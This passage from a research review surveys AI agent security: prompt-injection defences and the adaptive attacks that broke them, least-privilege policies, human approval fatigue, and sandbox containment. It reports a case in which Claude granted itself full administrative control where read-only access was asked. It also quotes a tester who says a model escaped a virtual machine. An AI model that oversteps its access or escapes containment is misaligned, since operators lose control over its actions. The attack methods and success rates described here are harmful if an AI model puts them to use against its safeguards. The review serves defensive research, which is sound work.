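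Nine models scored between 13% and 73% on 9,160 such cases. More capable models often did worse than weaker ones from the same family, with GPT-4 at 21% and GPT-3.5 at 57%. Zverev and colleagues suggest that small models ignore the probe because they struggle to do two tasks at once. GPT-4's score rose to 95% with a prompt that marked the data and told the model not to follow instructions in it. However, GPT-4 had helped to write the test cases, and it still answered hundreds of probes in the data. Fine-tuning raised the average score for the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it also cut their average utility from 68% to 50%, which means they had started to ignore requests in the instructions too.

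A model could score close to 100% and still be easy to hijack. The score is an average over harmless questions in a single exchange, so it is weak evidence of how a model handles text that an attacker has picked because it works, or a long task in which an agent reads dozens of documents. Checking for a witness word also can't detect an unwanted tool call or a slanted summary.

### The rule that processors enforce

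Computers keep programs and data in the same memory. Attackers once exploited this by sending a program an overlong input that contained machine code. The excess overwrote the address of the program's next instruction, so the processor ran the attacker's code. Under the modern rule, W⊕X, a region of memory may be writable or executable but not both. The operating system marks each region, and the processor will not run code from a region marked non-executable.

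The rule works because reading and executing are different operations in a processor, and the hardware can allow one and forbid the other. A language model has no such separate operations, which was also David C's objection to the comparison with databases. It can only learn to respect a label, which Christodorescu and colleagues compare to building memory protection on a no-execute bit that works only with some probability.

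The processor rule was also less complete than the comparison suggests. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) notes that attackers got around it with return-oriented programming. In this technique, the attacker supplies only data, which makes the program run pieces of its own code in a harmful order. The planted facts are a close counterpart to this attack, since even perfect separation of instructions and data would let them through.

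### Marking data inside the network

Delimiters mark data with text, which an attacker can often imitate, so researchers have tried marking data outside the text. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary model, a word has the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, splitting the numbers into pairs and replacing each pair (*a*, *b*) with (−*b*, *a*). If the embedding of "send" starts with 0.3 and 0.8 in an instruction, it starts with −0.8 and 0.3 in an email. The software around the model decides which tokens to rotate, so nothing written in the email can undo the rotation.

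The rotation adds no parameters, but the model has to learn what it means. The researchers fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions that included no attacks. Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of the same models trained with delimiters, and usefulness barely changed. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of pre-written indirect injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The drop on the second set varied widely between models, from 47% to 8% for Qwen3 8B but only from 43% to 41% for Llama 3.1 8B.

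Another experiment supports the claim that the rotation itself was responsible. When the researchers gave the probe instruction embeddings and changed nothing else, the trained model obeyed the probe almost twice as often.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ASIDE on agents and found that it completed only 10% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and almost none on three other agent benchmarks, because it could not produce usable tool calls. Three of the researchers had also worked on ASIDE, so a bias against it is unlikely. The failures may be partly due to the training data, which consisted of single questions and answers. The original ASIDE paper tested only single exchanges and left longer conversations to future work.

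Shilov and colleagues put the boundary in the attention heads instead. These are the components that decide, for each new token, how much to draw on each earlier one. The software labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format, and each head learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each kind. If *z*ⱼ is a head's usual score for token *j* and *s*ⱼ is the gate for that token's label, the token's share of the attention becomes

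$$\tilde a_j = \frac{s_j\,e^{z_j}}{\sum_i s_i\,e^{z_i}}$$

Suppose a head would have divided its attention equally between the user's request and an injected one. With gates of 1 and 0.1, the request gets 1/1.1, or 91%, and the injection gets 9%. Other heads can keep their gates open, so the model can still read the document. (The gates also depend on the label of the token doing the reading, which the formula omits.)

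For Llama-3.3-70B, this meant training 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign, and leaving the rest unchanged. Changing so few parameters seems to protect the model's other abilities. On a general-knowledge test with five worked examples in the prompt, the gated Llama scored 55%, close to the original's 56%, while the SecAlign version scored 16%. The two defences performed about equally well on AgentDojo and similar benchmarks with pre-written attacks.

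*Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes another way to annotate tokens inside the model. On a set of 165 attacks used to test ASIDE, the method cut the success rate from 50.9% to 8.5%. These attacks all predate the defence, and a defence can do well on them without being secure.

### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results of attacking twelve defences. The paper argues that a defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed against that defence and revised until it works. The original evaluations of most of the twelve reported attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed lists of attacks or generic automated ones.

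Their attacks all repeat one loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each came to succeeding, selects the best and updates its method before the next round. They used four families:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to calculate which tokens to change. The researchers found these unreliable on language models and used them against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model. It had five tries per session, seeing the target's response and a score after each, and ran 32 sessions for each test case.
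- Search keeps a pool of promising attacks and has a language model produce variations on them, with up to 800 queries to the target per scenario.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest.

The researchers assumed different levels of access, from full knowledge of the model's weights to seeing only its output. In attacks on filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score, which an outsider might not have. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works at all, and they don't regard a day on a cluster of GPUs as a serious obstacle.

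The defences fell into four groups. Some, such as spotlighting and repeating the user's request, add instructions to the prompt. Some train the model, some filter its input, and some rely on a secret check. MELON, which is in the last group, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs.

The table gives AgentDojo results for the seven defences that the researchers added to existing models. They used 80 attack scenarios and measured ordinary tasks separately. In each pair of attack success rates, the first is for AgentDojo's own fixed attack and the second is for the adaptive search.

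| Defence | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini / GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 74% / 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 75% / 76% |
| Repeating the request | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 73% / 75% |
| Protect AI filter | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% | 39% / 42% |
| PIGuard filter | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% | 39% / 54% |
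| PromptGuard filter | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% | 72% / 77% |
| Model Armor filter | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% | 59% / 61% |
| MELON | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 58% / 66% |

GPT-5 Mini's first row, with no added defence, is the best argument for adaptive tests. The model resisted every fixed attack, but the adaptive search hijacked it in three quarters of the scenarios. Spotlighting and PIGuard each brought that figure below 50%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise it again, but they did not test this. PIGuard also left both models completing far fewer ordinary tasks.

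Among the defences based on training, Meta-SecAlign's reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo rose to 96%. An attacker using reinforcement learning broke StruQ in every case tested. It couldn't forge StruQ's markers, but text that resembled a system message was enough. Data Sentinel, the other defence with a secret check, had reportedly missed almost no attacks, but the attacker got past it every time while making the model perform a different task. Knowing the defence's design helped the attacker but wasn't essential. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 95% of the time with that knowledge and 76% without it.

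The remaining two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks by users. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. These results are weak evidence about injection, because a model can refuse harmful requests and still confuse data with instructions.

More than 500 people entered the human contest, which had $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Entrants could watch the agent's tool calls as it processed their text, but they weren't told which model they faced or whether it had a defence. Together they beat every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of those 29. Three people tried all 29; the best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

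Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures can't be compared across defences. They followed each original paper's test where they could, so benchmarks, goals and attack methods differ. They also left out designs such as CaMeL, because an attack can't succeed in most of the chosen scenarios if the agent plans before it reads anything hostile. Their results are strong evidence against relying on trained separation, prompts or filters, but not against controls outside the model. None of the twelve defences they tested marked data inside the network the way ASIDE does.

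### Defences tested since

Heads of Security has since been tested in a similar way, though with automated attacks and by its own designers. They used RL-Hammer's method to train each attacker against one model, then tried every attacker on every model. The strongest attacker succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against its SecAlign version and 10% against the gated version. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 99%, 82% and 1%.

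These low rates may be partly due to weak attackers. An attacker learns from its successes during training, and the one trained against the gated GPT-OSS succeeded in only 3% of its practice attempts. It ended up less effective against that model than the attacker trained on SecAlign. A more persistent attacker, or a person, might find attacks that it missed.

The designers also tested the defence against an attacker with full access to the model's weights, using an attack that 50 rounds of automated work had improved against it. On AgentDojo, the attack needed about 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per case to succeed half the time, compared with 2.2 × 10¹⁶ without the defence. One data-centre GPU can manage 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the defence lengthens the attack from about four minutes to ten. Gates therefore offer real protection against attackers who can only send text, but little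 against those who have the weights, as anyone does for an open model.

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) reports better results against attackers who have the model's weights. The application labels each token with its origin, and the model carries these labels as it processes the text. With this defense, the success rates of two published attacks on Llama-3-8B fell from 50.7% to 1.4% and from 47.8% to 0.9%. The paper's explanation is that no wording can change a token's label. That is true, but an attacker only needs to find text that the model acts on despite its label. Both attacks were general methods from earlier work, so the test falls short of the standard that Nasr and colleagues set.

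Researchers have also tested filters against adaptive attacks. The detector in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) did clearly worse against adaptive attacks than fixed ones. Training it on paraphrased attacks brought the attacks' success rate below 10% on an adaptive version of AgentDojo, with a small loss of usefulness.

### Instructions that an agent needs to follow

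All these tests count a model as failing if it follows an instruction in the data, but an agent sometimes should follow one. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The page shows that the issue depends on another one, and a good agent would read and summarise both. Text on a web page has then changed the agent's task, as it does in an injection.

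Software documentation is a harder case, because an agent can't use an unfamiliar tool without following its manual. Many agents also load "skills", which are packaged instructions that other people have written for particular jobs. A model that never followed instructions in outside text couldn't use either.

One compromise, which He and colleagues tried to teach their agents, is to let outside text supply the means but not the goals. An installation guide that says to run a script first supplies a means, but an attacker can also present a harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. Nasr and colleagues call this a common technique, and it defeated the defence that repeats the user's request. To tell the two apart, an agent has to know whether the step is needed, so it still has to judge context.

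Developers could instead label some sources as trusted. The gates allow this, and Shilov and colleagues claim protection only where outside content is meant purely as data. But if an agent trusts a manual, anyone who can write or edit that manual has the same authority as the user. A browser can check that a script from another site hasn't changed since the page's owner approved it, but nobody has approved the instructions an agent finds during a task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore calls for a deterministic mechanism to decide when a new instruction is safe to follow, and lists this as an open problem alongside separating instructions from data.

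### What would count as an answer

Pant and colleagues claim to have settled part of the question by proving that perfect prevention of injection is impossible in models that process instructions and data together. Their argument starts from how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

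$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions of representations and 1 if these never overlap. With TV at 0.9, even the best possible detector would be wrong 5% of the time. Ordinary embeddings must overlap, since "send" has the same one everywhere. For deeper layers, where the model has taken context into account, the proof assumes an overlap. The ASIDE experiments cast some doubt on that assumption, because a simple classifier could reliably distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens after several layers of an ordinary model. The model may have the information and fail to act on it.

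The proof's other main step is that training covers finitely many examples, while an attacker can word or encode the same request in unlimited ways. Good behaviour on the examples therefore can't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. This is correct, but it doesn't show that every trained model has a flaw. Pant and colleagues exempt ASIDE from their theorem because text can't forge its rotation. That exemption seems too generous, since ASIDE also learns what the rotation means from a finite set of examples.

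Their definition of security is a bigger problem. It requires a model's decisions about tool calls and refusals to depend on what the outside text means, not how it is encoded. A model that refused every tool call would meet this condition, and so would one that obeyed every injection regardless of wording. A useful impossibility proof would have to exclude the first model by requiring some level of capability, and a useful definition would have to exclude the second.

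*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) accepts that a defence inside the model can be measured but never guaranteed, so it places its guarantee outside the model. In its tests, all 12 attempts by an attacker to authorise an action failed, even when the attacker knew the whole design. Injected text still sometimes changed the model's answer, for example by turning it into a haiku.

Settling whether a model can keep instructions and data apart requires a precise definition of that separation. The definition would have to cover long tasks and text chosen by an attacker, and state which outside instructions an agent may follow. Researchers could then build a model that completes about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected one, and prove that no outside text makes it violate the definition. Alternatively, they could prove that every model capable of those tasks can be broken by some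 text. Until then, they have to rely on adaptive tests, which can show that a defence is broken but never that it is secure.

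## Whether an agent's access can be cut to what its task needs

Even if no model can reliably keep instructions and data apart, designers can limit what a hijacked agent can do. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) notes that an attacker who gets hostile text into an agent's context can currently use every tool the agent has. Under least privilege, the attacker would get only the tools that the current task needs, but it is hard to work out which tools those are.

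Limiting access to what a task needs is easier for a phone app than for an agent, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains. The app's developer knows in advance what the app will do, chooses its permissions from a fixed list, and shows them to the user at installation. An agent's tasks come later from its user, who describes each one in ordinary language, usually leaves things out, and may change the task halfway through. Someone or something has to predict from the request what access the agent will need, and revise the prediction as the work proceeds. Logging in doesn't solve this because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

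### Booking a trip to Lisbon

Suppose a user who will be speaking at a conference tells an assistant, "book my trip to Lisbon". Like many assistants, this one has permanent access to the user's mailbox, calendar, files, browser and saved payment card.

| Step | Access the step needs | What the assistant can also do at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Find the dates | Read one calendar entry and the organisers' email | Read every email and file |
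| Compare flights and hotels | Search the web, with no personal data | Put the contents of the inbox into a web address |
| Book the flight | Use the passport details and make one payment to one airline | Pay anyone any amount the card allows |
| Book the hotel | Make one reservation for those nights | Cancel other reservations |
| Record the trip | Add entries on those dates | Delete the rest of the calendar |
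| Tell the organisers the arrival time | Send one message to one address | Send anything to anyone |

The assistant can't know about the last step until it reads the email in which the organisers ask speakers for their arrival time. A system that fixed all permissions at the start would have to leave this step out or allow the assistant to send email just in case. A system that adds permissions along the way has to decide whether a request in an email justifies a new one, and an attacker could make a request in the same way. Adaptive least privilege, the Frontier Model Forum's name for granting access only while a task requires it, would mean granting the access in each row of the table for that step and then withdrawing it. The system would need a reliable way to tell what the current step is and whether the user would want it.

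### Two simple rules

Developers can avoid predicting what access a task needs by prohibiting certain combinations of access. Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Companies have usually fixed the resulting flaws by closing the route through which data left. But users who connect tools from different makers can recreate the combination, and no single company can prevent that. One connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, had all three by itself. It could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish changes that exposed that code.

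Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three must not run autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable check. "Changes state" covers payments and deletions, which the trifecta omits because they don't require sending data out.

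The Lisbon trip needs all three properties. In Meta's example of a travel assistant, the agent keeps [A] and [B], and the developer restricts [C]. The user confirms every reservation and payment, and the assistant opens only web addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones it has composed. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For instance, it can browse without private data, then gain access to internal systems once its outside communication is turned off. Switching doesn't help with the trip, because the airline needs the passport details and the payment at the end.

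Both rules therefore exclude some of the agents people most want, such as one that answers strangers' emails or books travel while its user is asleep. Meta admits that its rule fits background jobs poorly, since asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective. In its example, a coding agent with access to production systems has to filter its sources by author, and a person must review any exceptions.

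Some attacks need only two of the properties. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because it covered more than data theft, but then added a correction noting that untrusted input and the ability to change state can together cause harm even without private data. Meta's example research assistant has this pair. It browses without the user's logins but may fill in forms on any site, so injected text could presumably make it post spam. An agent with untrusted input [A] and access to private data [B] can also mislead its user. It might recommend a hotel because of text planted in a review, and the user would confirm the booking in good faith. Willison argues from the design and does not count such attacks, so it is unclear how common they are.

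### Turning a request into a policy

A more precise approach is to write a new policy for each task and have a reference monitor enforce it. For the trip, the policy might allow one payment of up to €400 to an airline and one message to the organisers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a criterion for a correct translation. Let *N*(*s*, *a*) be what the request implies about action *a* in situation *s*, either "allow" or "refuse", and let *P*(*s*, *a*) be the policy's decision. Then

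$$P(s,a) = N(s,a) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ in every situation } s \text{ that can arise}$$

The paper calls this mutual entailment. An attacker can use anything the policy allows beyond the request, and legitimate work stops if the policy refuses something the request covers. Nobody can check the equation directly, because *N* depends on the meaning of an ordinary sentence. The paper divides the difficulty into three open problems: grounding, checkability and synthesis.

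Grounding means connecting the user's words to particular tools and values, which is necessary because the monitor sees only tool calls. "Book my trip" doesn't specify which websites to trust, what price is too high, or whether a taxi from the airport is part of the trip. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a small part of this by having a language model read tools' names and descriptions and sort the tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. When Yan simulated a rule against each kind of action, the model failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and it blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Yan chose many ambiguous tools, so the error rate may be lower on ordinary ones, but none of the descriptions was deliberately misleading, as an attacker's might be.

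A policy is checkable if someone can tell whether it matches the request. Careful readers can disagree about what a sentence means, so an automatic check can give only a probable answer. The paper suggests that limiting the form of the request, or the policy language, might make the check reliable enough. For the trip, a booking form with fields for destination, dates and maximum price would limit the request in this way, but filling it in is part of the work the assistant was supposed to save the user.

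Synthesis means writing the policy. The paper calls for a procedure with a known limit on how far its policy can depart from the request, and a way to refine the policy as the task develops. Existing systems typically ask a language model for a policy and don't validate it. These policies can grant more access than the task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude had to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control.

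*Reparo* (2026) measured how well language models write access policies in general, not specifically for agents. After automatic repairs, 99% to 100% of the policies were valid, meaning that the checking software for each policy language accepted them. Validity was a poor guide to correctness. Generated policies made the same decision as the reference on 98.2% to 99.6% of test requests in one language, OpenFGA, but only 82.0% to 86.5% in Cedar and 76.3% to 80.2% in Rego. Agreement was lower in languages whose decisions depend on more conditions. This is discouraging for agents, whose permissions may depend on an amount, a date and a recipient at once. Even 99% agreement could be inadequate if the remaining 1% includes a payment, because an attacker will look for the cases where the policy is wrong. Strict enforcement doesn't help, because, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes, a deterministic policy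 isn't necessarily a correct one.

### What policies for single tasks have achieved

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent's access policy change during a task but controls how it changes. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model writes the first policy from this request and allows only a search for that email. Alice's list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, so the model proposes permission to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model allows posts only to that name.

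One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this misleads the policy-writing model, the model will propose permission to send email. A solver, software that checks logical conditions, compares each proposed policy with the current one. The change takes effect immediately if the new policy allows only calls that were already allowed, and otherwise needs approval. The agent's access therefore can't grow without approval, even if the model is misled. Conseca, the system by Tsai and Bagdasarian, fixes its policy at the start of a task, so it couldn't handle Alice's list.

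With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent stopped most attacks on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. But Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee had no effect. The low rates must come mostly from GPT-4o, which seldom proposed the permissions that the attackers needed. This is encouraging about the model's judgement, but the design was meant to make security independent of that judgement. Three kinds of attack aimed at the policy writer, one of them an automated search, raised the success rate only slightly.

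Refusing every expansion was the most secure of the automatic settings, but it would stop Alice's task as soon as the agent had found her email. No attack succeeded with a human reviewer, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject an attacker's address, so the result partly follows from that assumption. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. Human approval answers this objection only if the reviewer pays attention.

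Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, which suggests few interruptions for the user, though the number also depends on how many updates a task involves. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, because an attacker who controls the information could mislead a person in the same way. That reason is fair, but such attacks would affect the Lisbon trip, and a policy on tool calls would do little to stop them.

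There is less evidence about how much legitimate work these policies block. With Conseca's policies, the agent completed an average of two fewer tasks out of 20. The policies blocked some steps that a task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty file for a summary, and the agent failed to find another way. With a permissive policy that prohibited only deletion, the agent completed 1.8 fewer tasks and had no protection against the planted email.

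*SkillScope* (2026) tested the narrower ability to judge whether an action uses more privilege than its task needs. About 7% of the actions it flagged were legitimate, and it missed about 7% of the excessive ones. *ActGov* (2026) proposes having a language model draft the policy, then using records of harmless tasks to find rules that are too strict.

Developers can also train the model to request less access. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a trained model stayed within safe limits in all 1,020 runs on kinds of task it wasn't trained on, compared with 689 for the original model. Such training should reduce the number of unnecessary requests a monitor has to refuse, but it doesn't replace the monitor, because an attacker who takes control of the model can make it request access its task doesn't need.

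### People as the last check

Meta's rule and Progent both leave the difficult decisions to a person, but experience with older software gives little reason to trust that approach. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies in which few people read or understood the permissions an app requested at installation, and in which people accepted consent dialogs because they looked familiar.

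According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands that an attentive user would also approve, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's controlled test is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue.

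The testers were working on an artificial project and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing approval prompts with its own classifier. Still, a developer who rejected three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did would approve more than half of them.

The approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents. In 80 of these, users had allowed the agent to act without asking them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

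Approval prompts also can't help when an agent exceeds its task without triggering one. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described agents that did more than they were asked while staying inside the allowed workspace. The same study suggests that people who keep approving requests may be tired or under pressure to deliver, so a tool shouldn't treat their approvals as a sign of growing trust.

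### Attempts to ask less often

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some products that ask the user to approve a whole plan at once, and others that ask only when an agent tries to leave its sandbox. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission prompts, so they probably read plans more closely. But many may reject a plan because they dislike the proposed code, not because they have noticed a danger. A plan approved at the start also can't include steps that the agent discovers later, such as the message to the organisers in Lisbon.

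Many users have reduced the number of permission prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Yan tested whether standing rules work better when ordinary people write them. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group had to allow or refuse every action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of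 consequence.

| Design | Excess actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Review by a model | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Users' own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup |

Users' own rules gave the weakest protection, although the difference from model review was not statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the excess actions, compared with 40% in the group that received a prompt for every action. People who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts, which may explain part of the gap in approval rates, but it can't explain why the group that set rules blocked fewer excess actions overall.

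In the group with model review, the model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, but they approved 46% of them. Better detection is of limited use if an inattentive person makes the final decision.

Anthropic's auto mode lets a classifier block actions by itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents it as a response to approval fatigue. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands shown to the 1,053 testers, and its block rate did not fall as sessions went on. According to earlier Anthropic figures reported by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of real traffic and missed 17% of real actions in which the agent had overstepped.

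Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these were file edits, which bypassed the classifier. Auto mode did better on Anthropic's commands, catching 89%, partly because those were dangerous whatever the user wanted, whereas the ambiguous cases depended on what the user had meant to allow. Policy generation faces the same difficulty, so handing approval to a model doesn't avoid it.

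### The trial that nobody has run

Evaluations of an access control need to measure how much harmful access it prevents, how much legitimate work it blocks, and how often it interrupts the user, because it is easy to improve any one of these by making the others worse. A policy that refuses every request prevents all harmful access but blocks all legitimate work. A system that asks the user to approve every request appears safe only as long as the user keeps reading the prompts.

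Shi and colleagues measured attacks and completed tasks, but they simulated the person who approves actions. Anthropic used real people but did not report how often safe commands were wrongly blocked in the same experiment. Yan came closest to a full measurement, counting excess actions, required actions, prompts and time in one study, but no attacker took part, the actions had no real consequences, and a session took about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited extra participants for the group with its own rules after the initial random assignment.

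A better trial would follow people for several weeks as they used agents for their own work. Researchers would randomly assign them to permanent access, an approval request for every action, or a policy generated for each task. The researchers would plant attacks revised to beat each control and intercept any harmful action before it took effect. The trial has to be long because people pay less attention to approval requests as they see more of them. It also has to include tasks like the Lisbon trip, in which it becomes clear only partway through that the agent needs a permission.

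If generated policies prevented most of the harmful access, and participants finished about as many tasks as with permanent access and still refused bad requests for more access in the final week, the trial would show that designers can cut an agent's access to what its task needs. If participants approved the attacker's requests as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, least privilege would work only for tasks whose required access someone can list in advance.

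## Whether containment holds against a capable agent

A policy that allows exactly what a task needs gives little protection if the agent can break the software that enforces it. Containment puts the limits outside the model, so that they hold whatever the model has read or decided. Every containment method relies on other software working correctly, and the methods differ mainly in how much software that is and how much of it the agent can interact with.

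### What each method has to trust

A computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, controls every program's access to files, memory and the network. An operating-system sandbox gives the kernel rules for one program, for instance that it may write only to a project folder. *Sandlock* (2026) describes such a sandbox for Linux that needs no administrator rights and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. Speed matters because agents run many tiny programs, and setting up a container or a virtual machine can be excessive for a piece of Python that finishes in 50 milliseconds.

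A container gives a program its own view of the file system and the network, but it uses the same kernel as everything else on the machine. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that a single flaw in that kernel is enough for an escape. gVisor reduces the exposure by handling the container's requests in a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents deployed in healthcare, reports that this adds 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and 20% to 40% overhead when reading files. Those agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model response, so the delay hardly mattered. It could matter more to a coding agent, which reads files constantly while it builds software.

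A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. An agent that takes over this inner kernel must still break the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the hardware, to reach the host. Cloud companies run customers' code in microVMs, virtual machines that keep the inner system to a minimum. *SideKernel* (2026) uses a microVM to confine coding agents on Apple computers. It describes microVMs as stronger than containers, but leaves open whether they are stronger than the rule-based sandbox built into macOS, because the answer depends on the attacker.

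None of these isolation methods controls what an agent sends through a permitted connection. Operators can route its traffic through a proxy that forwards requests only to approved sites. They can also keep passwords and access keys in a separate service, which adds them to requests that have left the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* (2026) combines a microVM with both controls and signs a record of each decision so an outsider can check it later.

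| Method | Parts that must work correctly | Harm still possible if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Host kernel, sandbox rules | Damage to files the rules allow |
| Container | Host kernel, container software and settings | Damage to files inside or shared with the container |
| Virtual machine | Virtual machine monitor, processor | Damage inside the machine, misuse of its connections |
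| Filtered network access | Proxy, list of approved sites | Data sent to an approved site |
| Separate credentials | Credential service | Misuse of the account without theft of the key |

CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives an example of the last kind of harm. The controls on an agent that handled gym reservations determined which function it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on.

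### Why a coding agent needs an opening

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a web application. The agent changes the code and runs the tests, which fail because a library is missing. It can't install the library without a network connection, so it can't tell whether the fix works. The operator therefore lets it download packages from a public registry, where anyone can publish.

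In March 2026, PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, carried a compromised version of LiteLLM for three hours. Dozens of agent frameworks depend on LiteLLM, and Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports nearly 47,000 downloads during those hours. A proxy that allows downloads from PyPI would have let all of them through. The operator could approve each package by a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents, which keeps out altered files, but then the agent has to stop whenever it needs a package that hasn't been approved.

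A company can also run a mirror, its own copy of the registry, so that agents don't contact the public one. OpenAI used internal mirrors in its research environment to reduce direct outside access and make installation more reliable. But every sandbox that uses a mirror depends on the mirror's security as well as its own.

### The objection from capability

Sceptics of containment argue that a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who says OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber succeeded against an ordinary virtual machine often enough to remove all doubt. The tester blames the machine's attack surface, meaning the features that an attacker can probe, which include even a display.

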